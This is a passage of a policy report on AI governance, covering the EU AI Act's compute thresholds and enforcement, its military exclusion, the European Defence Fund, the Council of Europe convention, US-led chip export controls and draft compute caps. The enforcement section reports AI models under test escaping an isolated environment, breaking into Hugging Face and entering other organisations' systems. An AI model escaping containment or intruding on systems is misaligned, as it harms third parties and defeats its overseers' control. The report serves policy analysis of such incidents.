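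A domestic law would be more useful than such a letter, because it would apply to a country's forces wherever they fought and would stay in force under a new president unless the legislature repealed it. In June 2026, Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills meant to preserve human accountability and judgment as the US military adopts AI, but Congress has passed neither.

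## European rules on large models and military AI

The European Union's AI Act sets binding rules for large AI models, though it does not apply to armed forces. It entered into force in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. It applies in all 27 member states and uses a threshold of training compute to decide which developers have the most duties. The EU did not need the consent of the United States or China to adopt it, and American and Chinese companies must comply with it to sell their models in Europe. European rules on autonomous weapons are much weaker, and the main one is a condition on research and development grants.

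### How the compute threshold works

The EU's AI Act has rules for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. As a working test, the European Commission, the EU's executive, treats a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP (the Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*). A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, which brings stricter duties (the Commission's text of *Article 51*). These large-scale risks include chemical or nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, mass manipulation and loss of control over the model, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

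Under the European Commission's text of *Recital 111*, the total includes all computation meant to improve the model before release, such as pre-training, generating synthetic data and fine-tuning. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training, 1 × 10^24 for generating synthetic data with another model and 1.5 × 10^24 for fine-tuning. No single stage reaches the threshold, but the total is 1.05 × 10^25, so the presumption applies.

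A company that adapts somebody else's model may also take on a developer's duties if the changes are large enough. The Commission's guidelines suggest that this happens when the adaptation uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the adapting company would have to use more than 10^25 FLOP, which very few do.

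Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that they will cross it. They usually know well in advance, because a large training run takes considerable planning and they allocate the computing power before they start (*Recital 112*, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya). The Commission can therefore learn of a model before it exists, if the developer reports honestly.

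A developer can contest the classification, but under the European Commission's text of *Article 52* it must show that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. Technology's Legal Edge adds that the argument must rest on the model's capabilities. A company whose large training run produced a mediocre model might succeed, but the classification stands if its evidence is too weak.

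The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. The criteria in Mishcon de Reya's copy of *Annex 13* include compute, the number of parameters, and the size and quality of the training data. The Commission could therefore designate a small but unusually capable model, which partly answers the objection that compute is a poor stand-in for danger. After six months, the developer may ask the Commission to reconsider if it has new reasons.

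The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a measure that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. The Commission says the threshold is under review. On Epoch AI's projections, the present figure will soon cover many models that are far from the frontier. Raising it would reduce their developers' paperwork, but better training methods let developers do more with the same compute, which is a reason not to raise it too far.

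### Duties above the threshold

The Act does not cap training compute or require a licence before a developer exceeds the threshold. Under the Act, a developer may train a model with 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the threshold.

The Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. A developer whose model is above the threshold must also test the model, including with deliberate attempts to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce systemic risks. It must report serious incidents and protect the model and its hardware against cyberattacks. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) notes that releasing a model under an open licence does not exempt its developer from these extra duties. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have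 until August 2027 to comply.

The Act does not specify how much risk is acceptable, but independent experts wrote a voluntary code of practice in 2025 that addresses this. Companies that sign its safety chapter set their own criteria for acceptable risk and promise not to continue developing or releasing a model that does not meet them. This promise is the closest the European rules come to a limit on training. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral have signed the code. Meta declined to in 2025, but the Act's legal duties still apply to it.

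### How the Act reaches foreign developers

The Act applies to companies that put AI on the EU market, wherever they are based, according to EU-OSHA's summary, *Regulation 2024/1689/EU* (2024). An American company that trains a model in Texas and sells access to it in Spain has the same duties as a French one. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a company also places its model on the market when it builds the model into a product, such as a chatbot, and offers that product in Europe. There is an exception for models that a company uses only for minor internal purposes, unless they pose systemic risk.

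The EU therefore has some influence over training outside its territory, where nearly all the largest runs take place. But a company can avoid the Act by staying out of the EU market. In 2024, Meta withheld some of its models from the EU, citing unpredictable regulation. The Act also does not reach foreign governments that train models for their own use, since they never enter the market.

No outside power, including the United States and China, has signed a protocol or made a similar commitment to respect the Act. President Trump regularly accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. The EU relies on companies complying to keep their European customers, but their home governments can still retaliate on their behalf.

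### What the Commission can do

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these rules through its AI Office, which, like Euratom's inspectors, deals directly with companies. It can use four main powers:

- request documents and information;
- evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so;
- require a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model;
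- fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

For a company with €20 billion in annual sales, the highest fine would be €600 million.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the Commission, when evaluating a model, to ask for its weights, its source code and access to the infrastructure that hosts it. This can include every level of access that the company's own employees have. The Commission may also require the company to switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators are testing. Independent experts must declare their interests, and the Commission must review any contracts they had with the company in at least the previous 12 months. These checks should help keep out inspectors who work for a competitor, but they also shrink the pool of qualified experts.

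In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there appears to be a breach and a risk of serious damage. Otherwise the process is slower, and a company that faces a fine has at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings.

A ban works best on models that a company runs on its own servers, because the company can cut off European customers. If a Chinese developer has already published a model's weights, the Commission can order the developer to stop distributing them, but European users who downloaded the weights will still have their copies.

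The AI Office is also small for its task. KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* reported that the office was hiring 38 more people to monitor companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. It had also opened a confidential channel for employees to report illegal conduct, which may be as useful as the extra staff.

### The first investigations

The Commission used its new powers within a month, sending two sets of formal requests on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In the first set, it asked developers of advanced models about security, outside testing and how they monitor models after release. It sent the second to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. Arab 48 adds that some of the companies it contacted were Chinese.

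Events over the summer had made questions about safety more pressing. In July, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from an isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. More than 700 AI agents took part. Anthropic then disclosed that its Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests. Its testing partner had misconfigured the environment and given the models real internet access, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*.

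Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that the Commission had sent both companies specific follow-up questions on Friday, 6 November. It asked how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents had occurred in Europe. The companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but Virkkunen said the Commission lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. This is a serious problem because the system depends on companies to report incidents.

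Both companies had replied by 24 November. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing the replies. The Commission has not fined anyone under these rules or removed a model from the market.

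The European Commission also wants to rely less on what companies tell it. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building its own secure environments for testing advanced models. Several European non-profit groups have asked for more in an open letter to EU leaders, Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. They object that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and they call for the capacity to check claims about compute and test results. A developer that used 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP but declared 9 × 10^24, just below the 10^25 threshold, would currently have a fair chance of escaping notice, at least until its model performed unexpectedly well.

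### Models that escape during testing

It is unclear whether the Act covers the incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question in October. The models that attacked Hugging Face were in testing, and the Commission's summary, *Scope and objectives*, says the Act does not cover research and development before a model's release.

Some legal experts conclude that the Act applies only to models already on the market. But in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official said that although the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, they would apply if a model left the test environment and affected the EU market.

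This reading is somewhat strained, because a company that loses control of a model has not offered it to anyone. The Commission has a better argument in Article 55, which sets out the duties for models with systemic risk. Companies must assess risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its sale or use (Mishcon de Reya's copy of *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*). If a company later sells the model, the Commission could argue that the company should have assessed those risks earlier. The argument is weaker for a model that never goes on sale. The Commission's guidelines don't settle the matter, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation (European Commission, *General FAQ*).

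If the Act covers only finished products, it places few limits on how a developer trains and tests a model, and some of the worst accidents could happen during those months.

### The military exclusion

The Act does not apply to AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", according to the text of Article 2(3) in ETO Agora, a database of AI laws. This exclusion applies regardless of who sells or uses the system, so it covers private arms companies as well as armies. It also covers software outside the EU whose output is used inside the EU for purely military purposes. For example, the Act would not apply if American forces at a base in Germany used targeting software on servers in Virginia.

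artificialintelligenceact.eu's copy of *Recital 24* gives the legal reasons. Under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state. Defence policy has its own chapter in the treaty, under which governments generally decide by unanimity and the Court of Justice has very little say. The recital also argues that international law is the more suitable framework for rules on lethal force. The AI Act itself rests mainly on the EU's power to regulate its single market. Lawmakers could not easily have used that power to tell the French or Polish army which weapons to use.

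The exclusion may still be wider than the treaties require. According to a critique on Verfassungsblog, a forum for constitutional lawyers, the national security part conflicts with earlier rulings of the Court of Justice. In 2020, for instance, the court held that EU law applied when Britain ordered telecoms companies to hand data to its intelligence agencies, and that a government could not avoid EU law just by invoking national security. A future ruling might narrow the exclusion for private companies. But the 2020 case concerned an older privacy law, and the court may hesitate to override such an explicit exclusion. A ruling on intelligence agencies and telecoms companies would also be unlikely to apply to battlefield weapons.

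For dual-use systems, the word "exclusively" matters. Mishcon de Reya's copy of *Recital 24* covers the mixed case. If a company sells a system for both purposes, it must comply with the Act, but the army's use of the system remains outside. Consider three examples:

- A company sells the same large language model to banks and to a defence ministry. It must test the model and report serious incidents, but the Act does not restrict what the ministry does with it.
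- An arms manufacturer builds target-recognition software that it sells only to armies. The Act does not apply to that software.
- A police force later uses the same software to follow suspects. The Act now applies, and the police must make sure that the system complies.

The first case gives the public some protection, because the developer has tested the model for systemic risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control before the army receives it. But these tests do not cover whether the model can tell soldiers from civilians.

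The second case is closer to an autonomous weapon, and it would fall below the compute threshold even without the exclusion. A manufacturer running 100 H100-equivalents at 40% utilisation for a week would use about 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly one four-hundredth of the threshold. That may well be plenty for software that recognises vehicles.

### The European Defence Fund

The EU's 2021 regulation on the European Defence Fund is binding and mentions autonomous weapons. The Fund pays for joint defence research and development by companies from several member states, with a budget of about €8 billion for 2021 to 2027. Under Article 10(6), it may not support the development of lethal autonomous weapons "without the possibility for meaningful human control over selection and engagement decisions" where those decisions concern "strikes against humans". It also may not support weapons that international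 law prohibits.

Under the rule's wording, a weapon qualifies for funding if human control is possible, even if its users can switch that control off. The rule does not define "meaningful". It covers only strikes against people, so a system that shoots down missiles is eligible, and the developer of a drone that hunts tanks could argue that its targets are vehicles. The rule also explicitly exempts early-warning systems and defensive countermeasures. This exemption is sensible in principle, because armies need defences against autonomous drones, but some of the same technology could help an attacker.

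Checks rely mainly on documents. Applicants assess the ethical issues in their own projects, and the Commission screens the proposals with help from independent experts. The Commission can reject a project or stop funding it. This gives it more control than most arms agreements provide, because companies must describe their plans before they can receive a grant.

However, the rule applies only to the Fund's own money. It does not stop a member state from developing, buying or using a weapon that the Fund has refused to support. Member states spent about €343 billion on defence in 2024, according to the European Defence Agency, more than forty times the Fund's seven-year budget. A company could in principle take EU money for a drone's engine and radio while its own government paid for the targeting software. The rule also expires with the Fund at the end of 2027 unless the legislation that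 replaces it contains a similar rule.

Even so, 27 governments have accepted a legal text that distinguishes weapons by the degree of human control. In Geneva, they could not agree on such a text with Russia and the United States. A bloc that wanted a real ban could start from this wording and apply it to its members' own purchases.

### The European Parliament's resolutions

The European Parliament has gone much further, though only in non-binding resolutions. In 2014, it called for a ban on the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons. In September 2018, it voted by 566 to 47 to urge the EU's governments to adopt a common position and work for a binding international ban. It repeated its call for a ban in a January 2021 resolution on AI and international law.

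These resolutions are not binding. In foreign and defence policy, the Parliament can ask questions and make recommendations, but the governments decide, normally by unanimity. A government that depends heavily on its army can therefore block a common position.

The Parliament had more success when it had a vote on legislation. Its one practical achievement on the subject came through its power over the budget, when it helped write the regulation on the Defence Fund and pressed to exclude autonomous weapons from the fund.

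### The Council of Europe's convention on AI

In May 2024, the Council of Europe adopted a framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which opened for signature that September. The Council, best known for the European Convention on Human Rights, is separate from the EU and has 46 members, including the United Kingdom, Turkey and Ukraine.

Outside powers can become full parties to this convention, whereas the nuclear treaties offer them only protocols. Several non-European countries helped negotiate it, and the United States and Israel signed on the first day, along with the United Kingdom and the EU. Canada and Japan signed in February 2025. Others can join by invitation once it is in force. China did not take part in the negotiations, and Russia has been outside the Council since its expulsion in 2022.

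The negotiators kept the obligations general to attract so many countries. Parties must make sure that public authorities' use of AI respects human rights, and must address the risks from private companies, but they can choose how. The convention contains no compute threshold. A conference of the parties reviews their reports, but it has no inspectors and cannot punish anyone. But the convention permits only one reservation, for federal states, so a government that ratifies it cannot attach broad exceptions like those the nuclear powers attached.

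Article 3 of the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence excludes matters of national defence from the convention. Parties also need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, although those activities must still respect international law.

The convention enters into force after five ratifications, at least three of them from Council members, and had not done so by the end of 2025. The United States signed it under the Biden administration but is not bound by its terms without ratification. The convention shows that a regional organisation can write a treaty on AI and persuade a great power to sign it, though this treaty required very little of that power and nothing of its armed forces.

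### Is the Act enough?

Virkkunen thinks the EU has the tools it needs. According to Arab 48, she argues that the Act covers a model's whole life cycle and can keep up with new developments, with advice from a scientific panel of 60 experts. Her argument has some merit, because the Commission can demand more access to a model than any other proposed AI inspectorate has obtained in practice, and it can threaten companies with the loss of a large market. It has also been enforcing the rules for only four months, so the absence of fines does not yet show that it is weak. The groups behind the open letter accept much of this case and mostly want the Commission to use its existing powers in full, up to removing models from the market.

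Defenders of the military exclusion add that the Act was the wrong place for rules on weapons. Product law is meant to keep products safe for their users and the public, whereas weapons are designed to cause harm. An EU ban would also bind European armies but not Russia's, and Poland and the Baltic states would hardly have accepted that.

The argument against the Act's military exemption is that it leaves out the uses in which AI is most likely to kill people on purpose. From December 2027, the Act will apply strict rules to software that sorts job applications but not to military software that selects people to bomb. The recital refers such questions to international law, where governments have agreed only to keep working on "an instrument" until 2028. The exemption also gives European companies a small incentive to sell a doubtful system only to armies, because the Act imposes no duties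 on exclusively military products.

On balance, the Act is a good template for a bloc that wants to supervise large models, if the bloc has a market that companies are unwilling to leave. Latin America or West Africa would have a harder time making OpenAI hand over its weights. The Act is a poor template for limiting military AI, because market access gives the EU no leverage over an army that develops its own software. EU governments would instead need to agree on what their armed forces may buy and use. Those keenest on a treaty, such as Austria and Ireland, could adopt the Defence Fund's wording in their national procurement rules now. The effect would be small until one of the larger arms buyers, such as France, Germany or Poland, did the same.

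## Export controls on AI chips by a group of supplier states

States that supply AI hardware can influence foreign developers by refusing to sell it to them, whereas the EU does so by setting conditions on access to its customers. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. The Netherlands and Japan have also restricted sales of some of the machines. These are probably the only rules in force that limit how much training compute another country can obtain. They don't limit the supplier states themselves, so an American company may train on as many chips as it can afford. China never agreed to the controls and has made no commitments in return.

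### Who makes an AI chip

Producing an AI chip requires companies in several countries. The table lists the main stages, and its entries on manufacturing come from *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how governments could enforce AI agreements.

| Stage | What happens | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Engineers lay out billions of transistors (tiny switches) with specialised software | Mostly American companies, such as Nvidia, AMD and Google |
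| Lithography machines | A manufacturer builds the machines that print circuits with light | ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of the most advanced type |
| Advanced logic | A factory prints the processor onto silicon | TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all of it |
| High-bandwidth memory | Factories stack memory chips that can feed the processor data quickly enough | SK Hynix and Samsung, in South Korea, and Micron, in the United States |
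| Advanced packaging | A factory mounts the processor and its memory on a shared base | TSMC dominates |

Making a chip requires every stage of the supply chain, so a government that can stop one stage can stop production. This gives a few states something close to a veto. To become independent, China would have to replace all the foreign companies in the chain.

A supplier state's veto is weaker when buyers can use an inferior substitute. ASML's most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, whose 13.5-nanometre wavelength lets them print finer lines than its older machines, which use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light at 193 nanometres. SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, has no EUV machines in production, but it can print fairly fine lines by exposing the same layer several times with DUV light. Each extra exposure takes time and can introduce faults, so SMIC gets fewer working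 chips at a higher cost.

The United States can intervene at more stages of the chip supply chain than any other country. Under its foreign direct product rules, it claims authority over certain goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. TSMC and Samsung both use American equipment, so Washington can forbid a Taiwanese factory from making a chip for a Chinese customer.

### How the Netherlands and Japan joined

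In 2018, the Dutch government licensed ASML to sell an EUV machine to a Chinese customer. American officials then pressed the government to block the sale. It let the licence expire, and ASML never shipped the machine. In October 2022, the United States went much further and acted alone, barring American companies from equipping advanced Chinese chip factories. ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron could still sell there. The Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 states coordinate their export controls, was little help because it decides by consensus and Russia is a member.

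The United States therefore negotiated directly with Japan and the Netherlands. The three governments reached an understanding in January 2023 but did not publish its text. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment that July, and the Netherlands began requiring them for ASML's more advanced deep ultraviolet lithography machines in September. Neither country's rules named China, and each government kept its own control list and issued its own licences.

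In October 2023, the United States restricted exports of more chipmaking equipment. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) calls this an apparent attempt to match the Japanese and Dutch restrictions. The United States also claimed authority over some older ASML machines if they contained any American parts. A year later, the Dutch government took over licensing those machines.

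The United States used similar pressure in December 2024, when it extended its rules on foreign-made equipment and restricted high-bandwidth memory. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* (2024), the aim was to delay China's development of advanced AI and impair its domestic chip industry. The equipment rule exempted exports from Japan, the Netherlands and some other partners, but not from South Korea. An ally could keep control of its own exports by restricting them much as the United States wanted. This was a sacrifice for the Netherlands, since China was ASML's largest market in 2024 even with the restrictions.

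### What Pax Silica commits its members to

Pax Silica, which the US State Department launched in December 2025, is a larger and looser group. Seven countries signed its founding declaration at the launch, and it had 25 signatories by August 2026, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026). They cooperate on minerals, energy and factories as well as chips. Mondaq's *A Pax Silica Cheat Sheet For Business Cocktails And Other Occasions* notes that the declaration does not appear to bind its signatories as a treaty would, and that Taiwan takes part without having signed.

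On 15 November 2026, ten members signed a second text, the San Francisco Declaration, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces. They call the protection of sensitive technologies "a shared endeavor" and plan to set up working groups. They also reaffirm the importance of cooperating to enforce "our respective policies", which leaves each government to decide which products, if any, to restrict. The Netherlands, home to ASML, and Taiwan, home to TSMC, did not sign.

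Restriction is not the main purpose of Pax Silica. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, said in June that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). Members can get help buying American AI products, an incentive that an earlier American scheme lacked. That scheme, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, sorted countries into tiers, with 18 at the top. The United Arab Emirates, India and Singapore disliked being kept a generation behind, according to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed*. The Trump administration never enforced the rule, and all three countries signed in San Francisco.

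Singapore faced new controls despite its membership. The day after the signing, the United States named it as one of five countries where chips were at high risk of being diverted.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Until recently, Chinese companies could not buy the best American chips but appeared free to rent time on them in other countries. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of AI chips as a result, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). (Import figures alone don't show who used the chips, since American cloud companies also build data centres there.)

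On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, released a rule to stop this. It took effect three days later. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP). National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that access through an intermediary counts, and that a data centre may need permission for chips it already has. The rule also covers companies from 21 other countries, including Russia and Iran.

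TPP measures speed, adjusted for the precision of the numbers:

TPP = peak speed in trillions of operations per second × bits per number

An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000. The limit is therefore 12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the same figure. At 40% utilisation, 750 H100s would take almost 13 months to reach 10^25 FLOP, the European threshold. A company could still reach that threshold under the American rule, which limits the capacity it can rent, not the total computation.

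BIS adds up the capacity of linked data centres. A Chinese company could perhaps rent 700 chips at each of ten unconnected sites to answer customers' questions, but it would exceed the limit if it linked the sites to train one model. Suppliers might struggle to notice that the company had linked them.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the customer is. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports. BIS will consider how well each country controls its own exports. The Vanguard USA reports that Washington may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion.

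Enforcement depends largely on suppliers and data centres, which must find out who owns their customers. If a data centre will not disclose ownership, the supplier must resolve the matter before shipping. A data centre that already provides restricted access has 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

The rule may be open to a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had previously advised that renting out computing capacity fell outside export law, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. BIS had also supported a bill to give it authority over such rentals, but it now maintains that its 2023 rules already prohibited them.

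Companies still responded quickly. The developer Moonshot AI cancelled a $150 million lease of Nvidia chips, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*. Samsung and TSMC reportedly paused some shipments because the rule also tightens licensing when Chinese companies order advanced chips from foreign factories.

### H200 licences and Chinese import limits

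While it was restricting rentals, the United States was also allowing some direct sales. In December 2025, President Trump agreed to let approved Chinese companies buy Nvidia's H200, which has the same peak speed as the H100 but more memory. Under a rule in the Federal Register (2026), BIS now reviews applications for this class of chip one at a time, where it previously presumed that it would refuse them. The main conditions are:

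- sales of a product to China may not exceed 50% of the quantity sold for use in the United States;
- an independent American laboratory must test samples before export;
- the buyer must screen remote users and keep out unauthorised ones.

The first condition limits Chinese purchases to half of American purchases, so the limit rises as American customers buy more. If American customers buy a million H200s, Chinese customers may buy up to half a million.

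Between December 2025 and May 2026, BIS approved the sale of more than 879,000 of the 3.4 million chips that companies had asked to sell, according to congressional data cited in *Trump admin cleared over 879k AI chip sales to Chinese firms* (Goel, 2026). The approved buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as having alleged military links.

In July, a Commerce Department official told Congress that "very few" H200s had shipped, Shepardson and Freifeld reported. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of H200s and related products to China in the quarter to 25 October, which would be about 80,000 chips at an assumed price of $30,000 each. It then stopped shipping them without explaining why, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

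Beijing was responsible for much of the shortfall. It wants Chinese companies to use Chinese chips, and it requires import licences for the H200. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that ByteDance and Tencent had to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland, and Financial Express reports that around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. Chinese officials were also reportedly worried about hidden vulnerabilities, because the chips pass through the United States, where the government collects a 25% tariff (Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* (2026)). The testing meant to reassure Washington also takes place there.

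### How much computing China has obtained

Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's data, which match chips to their owners mainly through public records. The data attribute 1.12 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to China, or 5.5%. Epoch AI's estimate of China's share of computing power is nearly twice as high, perhaps because the two figures differ in how they count smuggled or Chinese-made chips. By either figure, the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong would have been a large addition.

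Estimates of Chinese production vary even more. In June 2025, the Commerce Department told Congress that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, could make at most 200,000 that year. It did not publish its method. Some private analysts estimated several times that number, partly because they counted chips that Huawei could assemble from processors made in Taiwan. TSMC had made these processors for another Chinese company, unaware that they were going to Huawei. American officials told the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that TSMC had made more than two million of them, enough for a million of Huawei's two-processor chips. In January 2025, after the case became public, BIS tightened the checks that chip factories must make on their customers.

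Epoch AI's upper estimate of chip smuggling is more than five times its lower one, because analysts must work from scattered cases and guess how many others they have missed. In one of the largest cases, US prosecutors said in December 2025 that a network had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, some under a false brand name. At $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips, less than 1% of Epoch AI's median estimate. Prosecutors have brought other cases, but most of the estimated total remains undocumented.

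Chips sold under license can also be diverted. New York Times reporters visited the offices of two supposed Chinese buyers, Maginfra and New Matrix, and found them empty, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *The Commerce Department approved sales of AI chips to Chinese military firms*. It is unclear whether BIS had approved sales to either.

Chinese models are closer to American ones in capability than the difference in hardware might suggest. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. It combined many benchmarks into one index and measured how long after each American advance the first Chinese model reached the same score. The gap had not clearly widened or narrowed. The comparison predates most of this year's models.

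A steady lag is hard to interpret, because nobody knows what it would have been without the controls. The early rules also had a large gap. Nvidia designed a chip for China, the H800, with slower links between chips to stay within the 2022 limits. The United States closed this gap in October 2023, when it stopped using link speed as a test, but H800s were already in China. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used 2,048 of them to train its V3 model, released in December 2024. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, so its main training run took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP (6 × 37 × 10^9 × 14.8 × 10^12), a third of the European threshold. Chinese developers can also learn from published research and from the outputs of American models, neither of which requires many chips.

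### Slowing a rival or training a competitor

Supporters of the controls argue that Chinese developers lack chips more than anything else. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was a bigger problem for his company than money. Supporters say the controls therefore delay Chinese developers and give the United States something to bargain with. Washington has treated the controls as negotiable. In April 2025, it halted sales of the H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market, and it reversed the decision that summer.

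Critics reply that the controls push China to build its own chip industry and cost American companies the revenue that pays for their research. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* reports both views but notes that Chinese policy already sought self-reliance. The controls may therefore have accelerated an existing effort.

The H200 episode is some evidence against the critics' claim that buying American chips would make China less determined to produce its own, since Beijing did not let the chips in when Washington offered them. But by then Beijing had seen American policy change several times and had good reason to doubt that supplies would last. It might have responded differently to an offer in 2022.

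The controls have mixed effects on the chances of a later training limit that applies to both the United States and China. They let Washington offer chips in exchange for Chinese acceptance of a cap and inspections, though no such offer appears to be public. Each advance in Chinese manufacturing makes the offer less valuable and adds factories that inspectors would have to monitor under a treaty that tracked chips. China might also refuse a cap that it expected to keep its industry in second place. If the United States wants to exchange the controls for a joint limit, it would probably get better terms now than after China can make enough good chips for itself.

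### One leader and no common inspectorate

The coalition can act quickly because one member makes most of the decisions. BIS put the remote-access rule into effect within three days of releasing it, without a vote by any partner, whereas the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons have gone on since 2014.

Allies that join US export controls have little protection if the United States changes its policy. The Netherlands and Japan gave up sales of chipmaking machinery to make it harder for China to produce advanced chips. The United States then licensed American companies to sell hundreds of thousands of such chips to Chinese buyers. Neither ally had a treaty right to object, and a future Dutch government might reasonably ask why ASML should keep losing business. A more durable coalition would need a common list of controlled goods that no member could relax alone, but the United States would have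 to give up some of its freedom to act.

The coalition also has no equivalent of ABACC or Euratom. An American company might design a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan. A Malaysian company might then install it, and a Singaporean intermediary might rent it to a customer in China. Each government sees part of this, and BIS relies on the companies to tell it about the rest.

The members' export authorities could improve on this without a treaty by matching shipping records for chips against delivery records, as nuclear inspectors do for uranium. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. If Malaysia shared those figures, BIS could compare them with Nvidia's sales records and ask about any chips that had not arrived.

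## Draft agreements to cap training compute

American-led export controls limit how many chips some other countries can obtain, but the supplier states may train models of any size. A compute cap would limit their training too. No government has adopted such a cap, and none appears to have formally proposed one. Researchers and campaigners wrote the existing drafts, the strictest of which would prohibit training runs that a large data centre can finish in a few days.

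### What governments have asked for

On 21 September 2026, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched a joint appeal about the most advanced AI models. The official text, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), contains three requests:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
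2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should explore creating an international institution that can set standards, enable verification and bring states together "when capability thresholds are crossed".

The call contains no cap on training compute. Its capability thresholds depend on what a model can do, and crossing one would lead only to a meeting. The call is not binding and does not specify the thresholds, so governments would still have to negotiate them, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out. Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).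 But the IAEA inspects nuclear plants under binding agreements with governments, while the call asks governments only to explore the idea.

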